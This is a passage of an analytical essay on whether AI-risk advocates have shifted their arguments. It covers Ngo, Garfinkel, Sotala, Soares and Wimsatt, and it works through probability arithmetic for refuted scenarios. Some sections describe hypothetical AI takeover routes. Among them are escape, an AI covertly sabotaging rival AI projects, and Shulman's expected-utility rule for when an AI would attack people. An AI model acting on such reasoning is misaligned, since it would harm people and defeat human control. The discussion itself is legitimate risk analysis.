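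3. *Prosaic alignment.* People build human-level AI without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence, and it soon dominates the economy. Companies and countries that slow down to get its aims right lose to those that don't, until nobody can correct the difference. Ngo takes this argument from Christiano.
4. *Human safety.* No person, and no institution anyone knows of, could hold absolute power for a very long time without its values going wrong. An AI that faithfully serves a good person is therefore not enough.
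5. *Misuse and vulnerabilities.* People could use AI to invent terrible weapons, to make a dictatorship permanent or to attack critical infrastructure.
6. *Large impacts.* AI will matter at least as much as the industrial revolution, so it is worth trying to steer. A stronger version says that humans will become the second most intelligent species and should expect to lose control of their future, as other species lost control to humans.

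Ngo was uneasy about having so many arguments. Weak arguments are easy to make up, he wrote, and one strong argument outweighs all of them. If a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", especially where people attach social importance to the belief. Ngo belongs to the movement that is accused of this.

He also gave a reason, which he credits to Beth Barnes, for not taking the warning too far. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared that one would be used deliberately or set off by accident, that the chain reaction would grow far larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety was in 2019, and its overall concern would still have been sound. The comparison shows that a movement with scattered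 reasons can be sound, but not that AI safety is, because unsound movements can have scattered reasons too.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions since the early days, thought the warning unfair if Ngo meant it for Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other early participants. Dai said that many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in early discussions but had received less emphasis or had not been written up clearly. He read Yudkowsky's early proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", as a response to the human safety problem. Under that proposal, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Early advocates also wanted a single AI in charge, partly because some of them, including Dai, feared that a world of competing AIs would end badly, for reasons similar to those in the prosaic alignment argument. Dai had also long argued that a good future requires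 answers to very hard philosophical questions, and he noted that Ngo's list omitted this argument.

Ngo apologised for seeming to target the early advocates and said he had meant to assess the field as a whole. In his view, researchers had become more worried about target loading and less focused on AI that improves itself, and more of them expected a slow takeoff. He said the idea that an advanced AI must pursue its goals insatiably had also drawn significant criticism. Speaking as a newcomer who might have the history wrong, he offered three explanations. Newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments, disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the original advocates might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because people had misunderstood the original advocates or the advocates had overemphasised some of their beliefs.

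Ngo would have been surprised if any one of these accounted for most of the change. He took both newcomers' new reasons and advocates' changes of mind as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. The newcomers had never given up an argument of their own, but their views still count as evidence because they had examined the original case and found it unconvincing.

Dai answered that even in an important field, some newcomers would disagree and some members would change their minds. Finding such people should lower confidence only if there were more of them than one would expect in such a field, and Dai did not think there were. Ngo replied that the expected amount had no special status. He had found more change than he had thought there was, so he lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and his confidence fell a little too. Dai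 then agreed that people who find more of this change than they had thought there was should become less confident.

They settled how to react to a surprise, but the harder problem is how often people in an unsound field would replace their reasons. If the rate were the same in sound fields, the turnover would not be evidence either way. Neither offered an estimate, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one.

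Another participant thought the emphasis had changed for a good reason. When AI could do very little, advocates had to explain how it could ever become able to take over the world, and they pointed to self-improvement. As researchers built more of the necessary abilities directly, advocates no longer needed that explanation. On this account, self-improvement became less prominent in the arguments because AI had progressed, so the change is not a reason to worry less.

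Ngo later added a note saying that his views had shifted significantly. He now saw maximisers, target loading, prosaic alignment and the stronger version of large impacts as facets of one core argument, which he called the "second species" argument, and he no longer really considered human safety an AI safety problem. That leaves roughly three of the original six arguments. On this view, an advocate who moves from maximisers to prosaic alignment isn't switching arguments, but also can't count the two as separate support.

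### Would anyone replace a sound argument?

A sharper version of the same dispute arose a few years after *Superintelligence*, when people were discussing why those who study AI risk tend to believe in it. A sceptic asked why researchers would change their arguments if the old ones were sound. People refine sound arguments, the sceptic said, but many of these looked new. Someone answered that different people were now writing them. The sceptic replied that this was still evidence against the old arguments, because new people would have used them if they had found them convincing.

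A defender answered that new work on a problem Bostrom had not discussed is no evidence that he was wrong. Another participant added that researchers had moved, with their funders' encouragement, towards problems on which they could make progress and publish. These replies seem right about research. Restating a book from 2014 does little for a researcher's career, so old arguments will drop out of the literature whether or not they are sound. The sceptic's argument works better for public advocacy, where people choose the reasons they think most convincing. If someone who used to warn the public about a sudden jump now warns only about misuse, they have probably lost some confidence in the jump, or think their audience has.

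The two sides also disagreed about what was new. The sceptic accepted that worries about the aims a system picks up in training refined the older worry about misalignment, but could not fit Christiano's "going out with a whimper", a gradual loss of control, into Bostrom's picture. The sceptic also thought that ordinary drift in values and competitive pressure would probably do more to ruin the long-term future than technical mistakes in AI. So someone can reject the 2014 argument, complain that its supporters have moved on, and still hold a view close to one of the newer ones.

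### Garfinkel's doubts

Within the field, the most thorough criticism of the classic arguments came from Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He first raised his doubts in a 2018 talk and explained them at length in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the arguments relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, and often assumed massive jumps in a single system's abilities for which he saw no clear reason. He also argued that if AI improves gradually, people should see small failures before large ones.

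He also objected to the inference that an AI will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead it to do so. He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody expects aeroplanes to fly with open windows. Engineers don't choose designs at random, so a prediction about a technology has to consider the process that produces it. This is a good objection to counting possible goals, but it doesn't settle whether training selects for safe aims as reliably as engineers select for closed windows.

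The newer arguments didn't satisfy him either. He was more sympathetic to some of them, but many consisted of little more than "a couple of blog posts", and he didn't want people to commit millions of dollars or change careers on that basis alone. He still ranked AI safety among the best things to work on, partly because so few people worked on it and partly because he saw no sure way to improve the long-term future.

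One listener replied that the classic arguments were overextended but not wrong, referring to the claims that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal, that most goals give it reason to seek power, and that progress will eventually be fast. In the listener's view, earlier writers had a vague philosophical picture that later writers filled in, and the only mistake was to treat that picture as the whole argument.

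Garfinkel largely accepted this about the claims on goals and power. He thought both claims were correct as usually stated but far from enough to establish a high risk, though many presentations had treated them as nearly enough. He did not accept it about the claim on speed. Yudkowsky had predicted sudden, extreme growth confined to one place, and if growth will not be like that, the classic case contained a false premise. "Overextended" is therefore a fair description of the claims about goals and power but too generous a description of the claim about speed, the one critics most often say advocates have abandoned.

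Garfinkel did think the older and newer arguments shared an intuitive core: if people create AI systems that are more powerful than they are and have different goals, they won't be able to stop those systems, and it may be hard to rule out small but important differences in goals. This core doesn't include a sudden jump, so someone who held it all along could stop expecting one and still have their main reason for worry.

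### When each route appeared

If the alternatives to fast takeoff appeared only after critics had refuted it, they would look like retreats. Whether they did depends partly on which criticism one counts. The economist Robin Hanson argued against fast takeoff in a long online debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, and Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, credits Hanson and Grace with good critiques written more than a decade before 2020. But he thinks an essay Christiano published on 24 February 2018 did much more to change minds within the field.

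| Route | Early clear statement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff with a misaligned system | Yudkowsky in the 2008 debate; at greatest length, Bostrom in 2014 | The target of both criticisms |
| Slower misaligned takeover | Christiano's writing on prosaic alignment, by 2016 | After Hanson, before the 2018 essay |
| Misuse | A report on malicious uses of AI that Garfinkel co-wrote, February 2018; as a threat of extinction, Ngo, January 2019 | After Hanson, and about the same time as the 2018 essay or later |
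| Gradual erosion | Christiano's "whimper" scenario and Adamczewski's value erosion, both 2019 | After both |

These are the earliest clear statements cited in the discussions of 2019 and 2020, and older ones may well exist. One of Adamczewski's readers was sure that some people in 2010 already thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They were not counted as part of the field until later. According to Dai, the fear of competing AIs is also older than the table suggests.

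The slower misaligned takeover is the important case because people who give up fast takeoff usually move to it. Statements of it appeared about eight years after Hanson's criticism, but Yudkowsky had not conceded to Hanson, so advocates were not retreating from a lost argument. The events around 2018 fit the charge of switching scenarios even less well. When Christiano wrote the influential criticism of fast takeoff, he already believed in a slower danger and had been writing about it for at least two years.

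Garfinkel was troubled by how long the criticism took to have an effect. He thought somebody could have written Christiano's essay in the mid-2000s, and little new evidence had arrived in the meantime, so he concluded that "something went wrong, epistemically". He partly blamed deference, which another participant had also seen around 2016, when people pored over brief, cryptic remarks that somebody had heard second-hand from a supposed authority. This is a fault in the movement, but it differs from switching scenarios because people held on to the old argument for years when they should have examined it.

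Suspicion is most reasonable about gradual erosion, which came last and also got its fullest statements last. In 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted decisive catastrophes, such as an abrupt takeover, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock brings it down. Jan Kulveit and colleagues followed in 2025 with *Gradual Disempowerment*. Both works supply some of the detail that Adamczewski had found missing, and both claim that the harm could be existential, a claim he had thought rare in arguments of this kind. A critic who calls this a retreat would have to show that the people making the argument had previously relied on fast takeoff.

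It is also hard to sort the arguments into old and new. Another of Adamczewski's readers pointed out that one early worry, whether an AI would keep its values while modifying itself, never depended on sudden growth. The supposedly recent worry about arms races depends on it heavily, because the countries racing expect a sudden gain in capability to benefit whoever reaches it first.

Some advocates also still argue for fast takeoff. In September 2021, Yudkowsky was still disputing Christiano's essay point by point (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because it is easier to add computing power to a machine than to enlarge the human birth canal, which limits brain size. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of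 self-improvement that makes it far more capable. Other advocates now state the case for misalignment without mentioning speed. The opening argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* says that people will build systems that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems capable enough to gain power.

### Whose reasons changed?

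Yudkowsky's case needs none of Ngo's explanations, because his 2025 book with Nate Soares keeps to misalignment, as his earlier writing did. Critics write about him more than any other advocate, but he is a poor example of someone who switches scenarios.

A change of emphasis describes Dai's case and probably Christiano's. Dai told Garfinkel that he had always been pessimistic about AI for reasons the classic arguments mostly missed, and that he had publicly criticised those arguments. Another participant thought Christiano might have held his concerns all along and only explained them publicly later.

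Newcomers seem to explain the change in the field as a whole more than anything else does, though the evidence is people's impressions. Garfinkel remembered a strong feeling, a few years before 2020, that AGI (AI as generally capable as a human) would arrive suddenly and that the risk was very high. He thought average views had since become less gloomy and people's concerns more varied, and that one reason was that less pessimistic people had joined. The same participant disputed much of this. They believed they and Garfinkel had both attended an AI strategy event in late 2017 or early 2018, and they did not recall a sudden takeoff being a common view there. Most people they could think of who had well-thought-out views in 2017 still held roughly the same ones. They thought younger people with backgrounds in machine learning had changed the mix of prominent voices.

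Rohin Shah, one of the people this participant had in mind, corrected part of that story. He said that he, Christiano and Adam Gleave had not come from machine learning, and he suspected that they had moved into it because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach. If so, they had rejected some of the field's older thinking on its merits, and Ngo counted newcomers of that kind as weak evidence against the original case.

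Their overall estimates probably differed as well. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah reports on four conversations with researchers, including himself and Christiano. The researchers found the traditional arguments relatively unconvincing and thought sudden jumps relatively unlikely. They were also more optimistic that people would solve the problem once there was more evidence about powerful systems. This counts against the charge that advocates who reject fast takeoff keep the same overall estimate of the risk. But the conversations record the researchers' beliefs at only one time, so they can't show that anyone's estimate fell.

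Some people changed their minds, though not all in the same direction. Holden Karnofsky and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy came to take AI risk more seriously in 2016. Garfinkel at first found the classic arguments quite convincing, but he came to doubt them and became less willing to urge others to enter the field.

Of the people who have described their own reasons, Garfinkel also comes closest to the pattern critics complain about. He gave up much of the original case but kept AI near the top of his priorities. He said that if the newer arguments turned out to have major problems too, he would probably still feel there was something to the core intuition. Rebutting a particular argument could do little to change that feeling. He was open about it, though, and did not treat the intuition as a substitute for the arguments he thought were missing.

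## Why might several routes support one conclusion?

The researcher Kaj Sotala set out the advocates' reply years before Gyges or the founders of Mechanize made the charge. His book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes critics who reject one premise of a catastrophe story and then dismiss the whole analysis. He thinks the right response is to look for other routes to the same outcome, to find out whether the risk depends on a premise that is easy to refute. People who work in security have to think this way, because blocking one route of attack doesn't protect against the others.

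### Taking one story apart

Sotala thought most discussion relied on a single story, in which researchers build an AI with general human-level abilities that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), a summary of the chapter, he agrees with critics that such a specific story has many burdensome details. He therefore breaks it into five questions and collects several answers to each.

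| Question | Answer in the usual story | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| How big an advantage does the AI gain? | Enough to dominate the world | Enough to kill ten million people or more |
| How capable must it be before it turns on people? | Extremely | Anything from barely to extremely, depending on its goals and situation |
| Where does its capability come from? | It repeatedly improves itself | Cheap hardware runs many copies; it excels at one thing, such as biological warfare or manipulation; people hand over power gradually |
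| How does it become free to act? | It escapes | Its makers release it for profit, on principle, in desperation or because they trust it; it stays confined but people follow all its advice |
| How many AIs are there? | One | Several |

A reader can build a scenario by choosing an answer from each row. In one of Sotala's examples, companies and governments hand over tasks because it benefits them, until AI systems make all the decisions. In another, Google follows the advice of an AI strategist, becomes too powerful for society to stop, and ends up running code that secretly sabotages everyone else's AI projects.

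He also imagines many fairly weak AI systems attacking people even though they expect to lose. To explain why they might, Sotala uses a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman. If P is the AI's chance of success, and U is how much it values an outcome, a rational AI attacks when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and continued cooperation 10. The AI will attack only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If it then learns that a rival AI is about to take over, cooperation might be worth only 2, and it would attack at any chance above 2 percent. A critic who proves that no single AI could dominate the world has not ruled out this scenario.

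The table yields dozens of combinations, but their number means little, because combinations that share an answer can fail together. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), an earlier blog post, Sotala listed four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage and noted that they were not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had gradually gained power could still find a way to make itself suddenly much stronger. Other writers divide the subject differently, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the categories in such lists as fairly subjective. One list has four areas of risk, another has two pathways, and another has six types based on who is accountable, but the choice of list doesn't change the risk.

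The 2016 post describes people turning over more and more of the economy to AI. It appeared two years before Christiano's influential criticism of fast takeoff and three years before his "whimper" scenario, so it is harder to argue that advocates turned to gradual loss of control only after losing the argument over fast takeoff.

Sotala's alternatives are less independent than they look because most of them rely on the same assumption about an AI's values. He writes that most arguments for AI risk combine a claim that AI may become able to do great harm with a claim that it may act on values that conflict with humanity's. His chapter varies the first claim and mostly leaves the second to other authors. A critic who showed that AI systems would reliably share human aims would therefore defeat most of his scenarios at once, though the one in which terrorists release an AI for their own purposes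 is a partial exception.

Some of Sotala's alternatives also support a smaller conclusion. He counts an event as catastrophic if it does serious damage worldwide and kills at least ten million people, but more than 99 percent of humanity would survive a disaster that killed ten million. He argues that such a disaster could disrupt institutions so badly that a later AI project goes even more wrong. That is possible, but an advocate has to argue for this further step before counting the scenario towards existential catastrophe.

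### Counting ways to fail

Nate Soares gets a much higher number by starting from what survival requires. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance of ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90 percent, because avoiding it requires many things to go right. Some concern the state of the world, such as whether a leading organisation has enough time to build an advanced system and give it the right aims. Others are technical, such as whether researchers notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Others concern the organisation itself, whose managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure. His figure covers only misalignment. He leaves out misuse because he is fairly optimistic about how people would handle it if they had already met all these requirements.

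Soares was answering people who thought he was predicting an improbable chain of events. In his view, it is survival that requires such a chain. If survival requires A, B and C, then the failure of any one of them is enough for ruin, so each condition is a separate way to fail. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each with a 70 percent chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, so the chance of failure would be about 83 percent even though each condition would probably hold.

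Soares admits that his conditions are correlated, since people who can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. This can make it much more likely that all the conditions hold. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity turns out to be competent. If it does, each of the five conditions has a 95 percent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 45 percent chance. Each condition still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises from 17 percent to about 40 percent. Soares rightly concludes that however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He says his argument would collapse if humanity rapidly became much more competent about advanced AI than it appears to be about everything else. Critics who say that advocates never name anything that would change their minds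 should give him credit for that, although he doesn't say how anyone would measure this competence.

He also concedes that some conditions can substitute for others. A very good technical solution might make up for bad management or poor international coordination. Multiplying the probabilities as if each condition were necessary therefore makes survival look less likely than it is.

The bigger gap in the argument is the step from a failed condition to a catastrophe. An AI might do things nobody wanted without killing everyone. If a failed condition led to catastrophe only 30 percent of the time, the 83 percent in the example would fall to 25 percent. A commenter called titotal also objected that Soares treats the victory of an early rogue AI as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that evolution barely selected people for scientific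 ability, so machines built for it should be able to do far better. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human study of Go after about 72 hours of playing itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint rather than a proof. It is a weaker hint than he suggests, because Go has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times, whereas an AI can't practise taking over the world. But he gave an argument for the missing premise, which titotal could then dispute.

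A critic can apply the same arithmetic to the steps that catastrophe requires. Somebody has to build a dangerously capable system, it has to have bad aims, its makers have to miss them, the system has to get out of control, and people have to fail to recover. If each step has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 17 percent. The advocate just used five figures of 70 percent to get 83 percent. Both calculations are correct, but the advocate assumes that several things must all go right to avoid catastrophe, while the critic assumes that several must all go wrong to cause it.

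EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Soares's disjunctive model with the conjunctive model of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring several conditions together. In a conjunctive model, the disaster can't be more likely than its least likely condition, while in a disjunctive model it can't be less likely than its most likely one. Both models are described as simplifications, because a real disaster might need two conditions together or a third one alone. The routes to AI catastrophe seem to fit that mixed description. If a route needs four steps and each has a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones, its probability is about 6 percent. Three independent routes like that give a total of nearly 18 percent, so the critic is right that each route is improbable, but the advocate is also right that the total risk is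 much higher than the risk from any one route.

Soares notes that his side often finds the "multiple-stage fallacy" in the critics' version. People commit it by splitting an event into many stages, giving each a lowish probability and multiplying the probabilities as if the stages were unrelated. He recognises that an advocate can make the same mistake with the stages of survival. Either side can make the outcome its opponent predicts look unlikely by splitting it into more stages.

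### What the examples are for

A comparison with early fears of nuclear weapons, which Ngo credits to Beth Barnes, illustrates the advocates' reply. One fear was a runaway chain reaction. Manhattan Project physicists investigated one form of this, in which a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not happen. That conclusion gave people worried about war no reason to relax. People in the 1930s also did not know that soot from burning cities might cause a nuclear winter. Their list of dangers would have been partly wrong and incomplete, but they would still have been right to worry.

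The comparison helps advocates less with probability. The nuclear fears were about different events, but most of them drew on one measurable physical fact, that fission releases millions of times more energy than the same weight of ordinary explosive. Advocates of AI catastrophe arguments have no comparable measurement connecting a system's ability to the harm it will do. People who feared nuclear weapons were also right only in the sense that the weapons were very dangerous, since the weapons have not caused an existential catastrophe in eighty years. Somebody who thinks AI is dangerous in that sense could put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 20 percent or at 2 percent.

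In the nuclear case, the energy release was the general reason for worry, and the scenarios were examples of what it could lead to. Some advocates think of AI in the same way. A mechanic might tell the owner of a thirty-year-old car that it won't survive a drive across the continent because, say, the radiator could fail. If the owner replaces the radiator, the mechanic will probably still advise against the trip, because cars that old usually break down somewhere on a journey that long. The radiator was only one example of what could fail, so replacing it barely affects the argument. But the mechanic needs to know how often old cars break down, and the owner is entitled to ask for that evidence.

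One advocate urged others to distinguish general from specific arguments and gave an example of each. The specific argument is that AI able to transform the world may well arrive this century, that something like Christiano's gradual loss of control is then plausible, and that it would destroy most of the value of the future. The general argument is that such AI may well arrive this century and would then be one of the best opportunities to influence the long-term future for the better. The advocate had heard people dismiss the whole case because there is so much disagreement about which scenarios are plausible, and replied that this disagreement counts only against specific arguments.

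That is true, but the general argument in this example doesn't mention danger, so somebody could accept all of it and still think catastrophe is almost impossible. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* comes closer to what an advocate needs. It argues that AI will probably change life faster and more dramatically than anything since the dawn of our species, and that rapid change is hard to steer when powerful countries, companies, people and AIs want different things, so the result could be very bad for human flourishing. A critic can dispute this without hearing a specific scenario, for example by arguing that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. But the paper claims only that a bad outcome is possible and deliberately doesn't estimate how likely it is. An advocate would have to add something to the argument to support a probability of 20 percent.

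General arguments are also poor guides to action. A reader who replied to the advocate pointed out that "the climate is messed up" is much less useful to know than that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth. The reader also imagined a safety researcher who persuades a newcomer that AI will have an enormous impact, which leads the newcomer to worry about racial discrimination and military use. The researcher welcomes this, then has the newcomer train AI with human feedback so that it doesn't pursue unintended goals. The newcomer accepted a general argument but ended up working on a specific problem that nobody had argued for. The reader found this very similar to a motte-and-bailey, and the advocate agreed that people should work on whatever problem actually convinced them.

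An advocate who treats scenarios as examples therefore loses little when a critic refutes one, but has to state and defend a general argument strong enough to support the advocate's probability estimate. In the invented debate that ended at 20 percent, the advocate offered three scenarios and no general argument, so if the advocate had one, the critic had no chance to answer it.

### Leaky buckets

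Philosophers of religion have had a similar dispute about arguments for the existence of God. A comparison usually credited to the philosopher Antony Flew likens failed arguments to leaky buckets, since ten won't hold water any better than one. Flew also argued in *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972) that believers carry the burden of proof. On that view, a believer can't meet the burden just by adding more failed arguments.

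Richard Swinburne, who argues that God probably exists, criticizes philosophers' unfortunate tendency to treat the arguments for God's existence in isolation from each other, in a passage from *The Existence of God* quoted by Apologetics315 (2009). As Czobel (2010) explains in *An Analysis of Richard Swinburne's The Existence of God*, he distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion more likely than not from arguments that only make it more likely than it was before. According to Internet Infidels' *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis*, which is critical of him, Swinburne examines six arguments for God's existence and one against, and concludes that none of the six alone makes it more probable than not, but that together they do.

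Several weak arguments can together make a conclusion probable. Suppose somebody starts with a 10 percent chance that God exists, or odds of 1 to 9, and learns three independent facts, each three times as likely if God exists as if not. Any one of them would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. All three together raise them to 27 to 9, or 75 percent. But if a critic shows that such facts are just as likely without God, they leave the probability at 10 percent, however many there are. Flew's comparison to leaky buckets therefore fits refuted arguments but not weak ones. In practice, people disagree about whether an argument is weak or refuted, and calling it a leaky bucket doesn't settle that.

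Swinburne's *The Justification of Theism* (1991) offers God as one explanation for many facts, including the existence of the world, its scientific laws and people's apparent experiences of God. The routes to AI catastrophe, by contrast, are separate possible events, so they can raise the total risk without supporting each other. Five independent routes with a 3 percent chance each give about a 14 percent chance that at least one happens, even though each route alone would cause little concern.

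A critic can refute an argument for a route without refuting the route. Suppose somebody argues that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen because a chatbot once gave them a recipe. If the recipe was useless, that argument gives no reason to expect an attack. Terrorists might still use AI to make a pathogen in some other way, and the chance of that is the same as it was before anyone mentioned the recipe. If a critic instead shows that the route is impossible, it no longer adds anything to the total probability of catastrophe. Advocates sometimes respond to a refutation of a route as if it refuted only one argument for it, and critics often claim to have ruled out a route when they have refuted only one argument.

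### When the supports share a flaw

Leaky buckets stacked inside one another can hold water well if their holes don't line up. The philosopher of science William Wimsatt worked out when arguments can support a conclusion in a similar way. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls a result robust if people can reach it in several ways that are at least partly independent.

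Wimsatt begins with Charles Sanders Peirce's remark that philosophical reasoning should be like a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Wimsatt points out that a long argument is less reliable than its weakest link, since it can fail at any link. If each of m steps has a probability p of error, and errors are independent, the whole argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m. With a 5 percent chance of error at each of ten steps, that is about 60 percent. When there are several independent ways to reach a result, it lacks support only if they all fail. Three independent arguments that each fail 40 percent of the time will all fail only about 6 percent of the time, so together they make the result more secure than the best of them does alone.

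Wimsatt thinks good scientific theories have this structure. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared such a theory to a bridge with more parts than it needs, so that if some pieces drop out, people can connect the rest in another way. When scientists find a contradiction in a theory, they lose the results that depend on it but keep any that have separate support. Critics of AI catastrophe arguments complain about almost exactly this behaviour, but on Wimsatt's account it is healthy, provided that the other supports really are separate.

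His main example of supports that were not separate comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists disagreed about group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps whole groups survive or multiply. Almost all of their mathematical models predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm selection on individuals, even when the two acted in opposite directions.

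Wade re-examined twelve of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions common among them. Every model made at least three, and five models made all of them. One assumption was that a single gene controlled the trait. Another was, in effect, that groups differed in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced. Each assumption independently made group selection look weaker than it was. The biologists had not conspired, and some were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt thinks they shared a habit of treating a group as just a collection of individuals, which made the assumptions look harmless.

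Scenarios of AI catastrophe could also share an assumption that goes unnoticed. Sotala openly takes the claim about values for granted, and Soares says that his conditions depend on human competence, so critics can challenge those assumptions directly. A less visible assumption is that governments and companies will see the danger coming and still do too little. Scenarios of takeover, misuse and gradual erosion all tend to need it, and their writers may not notice because it seems so obviously true. Critics should check their own arguments as well. In Wimsatt's example, the models that misleadingly agreed were ones that supported the sceptics, and a dozen reasons for thinking AI safe could all depend on the assumption that progress will be slow.

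Advocates can gain some support from having several arguments even if the arguments aren't perfectly independent. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* argues that when models with different false assumptions agree, their agreement can justify a small increase in confidence even if nobody has proved that the assumptions are independent, but that high confidence requires such a proof for every false assumption. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, warn that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories and still not be independent in the way that matters. For example, a mercury thermometer and a digital one work differently, but both will read too high if they hang in the same sunny window.

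Bales (2025) notes that his account of AI catastrophe and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh use different framings and evidence, and says this makes the case for taking a family of such threats seriously more robust. Two partly independent accounts can support that modest claim. Someone who cites their agreement as a reason to expect catastrophe would have to show that the accounts don't share a false assumption.

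## How far should confidence fall when one route is refuted?

How far confidence should fall depends on how likely the other routes were before the rebuttal, and on whether the routes can happen together, exclude one another or share a premise. The probabilities in the examples below were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of the real risk.

### Independent routes

Suppose an advocate gives fast takeoff a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe, misuse 5 percent and gradual erosion 5 percent. Suppose also that the routes are independent, so learning whether one will occur gives no information about the others. The world avoids catastrophe only if all three fail to occur, so the total risk is

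1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 18.8 percent.

If a critic shows that fast takeoff can't happen, the first factor becomes 1 and the total falls to 9.75 percent. The advocate should acknowledge that the total has fallen by about half.

Another advocate gives the same routes 80, 70 and 60 percent. The total probability of catastrophe is 1 − (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4), or 97.6 percent, and without fast takeoff it is still 88 percent. This person can concede the most likely route and still think catastrophe very likely without evading the rebuttal.

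Both totals fall by nine or ten percentage points, although one critic removed a 10 percent route and the other an 80 percent route. The size of the fall is the refuted route's probability multiplied by the chance that none of the other routes would have happened. That is 10 percent of 90.25 points for the first advocate and 80 percent of 12 points for the second. An advocate can therefore give up a probable route and barely lower their total only if the remaining routes already had high probabilities. A small fall is also justified if the refuted route was very improbable, but then the advocate should explain why they led with it.

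A listener can calculate the new total from the old one. If T is the old total and p is the probability of the refuted route, the new total should be (T − p) / (1 − p). The advocate in the invented debate started at 20 percent. If fast takeoff had a 10 percent chance, the advocate's estimate should have fallen to about 11 percent.

High probabilities for the other routes need their own justification, and it is easy to assign them by accident. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on how long civilisations survive, also multiplies the chances of surviving independent threats. Before taking any data into account, it treats every survival rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for each threat. On average, a civilisation then has a 50 percent chance of surviving each threat and a 2^−N chance of surviving N of them. With ten threats, the chance of disaster is 99.9 percent, and removing one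 lowers it only to 99.8. Someone who gives each route on a long list 50 percent because they have no idea will get a high total just from the length of the list, and refuting one route will barely lower it. An advocate whose total is above 90 percent, as Soares's is for misalignment alone, needs better grounds than that.

Most people are poor at this kind of multiplication. In an experiment by Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, participants divided a fixed budget among several independent existential risks and, on average, spread it too evenly. In the researchers' example, humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 to 9 does more good than raising the 40 to 80, because 9 percent of 40 is more than 4 percent of 80. The experiment tested budgeting, not responses to rebuttals, but it suggests that some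 advocates who misjudge how far their total should fall are simply bad at the arithmetic.

A reader pointed out to Elga, who agreed, that adding risks gives nearly the right combined risk when each is at most about 10 percent. The first advocate's routes add up to 20 percent, close to the correct 18.8 percent. The second advocate's add up to 210 percent, but a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

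### Rival scenarios

Some scenarios exclude each other. Takeoff, if it happens at all, will be fast or slow, so evidence against one is evidence for the other. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent given a fast takeoff and 20 percent given a slow one. The overall chance is the average, 30 percent. If a critic rules out fast takeoff, slow takeoff becomes certain and the overall chance falls to 20 percent.

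If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent whether AI takeoff is fast or slow, refuting fast takeoff leaves their total at 40 percent. Unchanged confidence therefore does not prove evasion by itself. Someone who thinks slow takeoff is more dangerous, because it gives more groups time to acquire dangerous systems, should even become more worried on learning that takeoff will be slow.

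Not every advocate can use this defence. People usually emphasised fast takeoff because it would leave no time to correct mistakes, which implies that a slow takeoff is safer. An advocate who argued that way for years can't claim after the rebuttal that speed never affected the danger.

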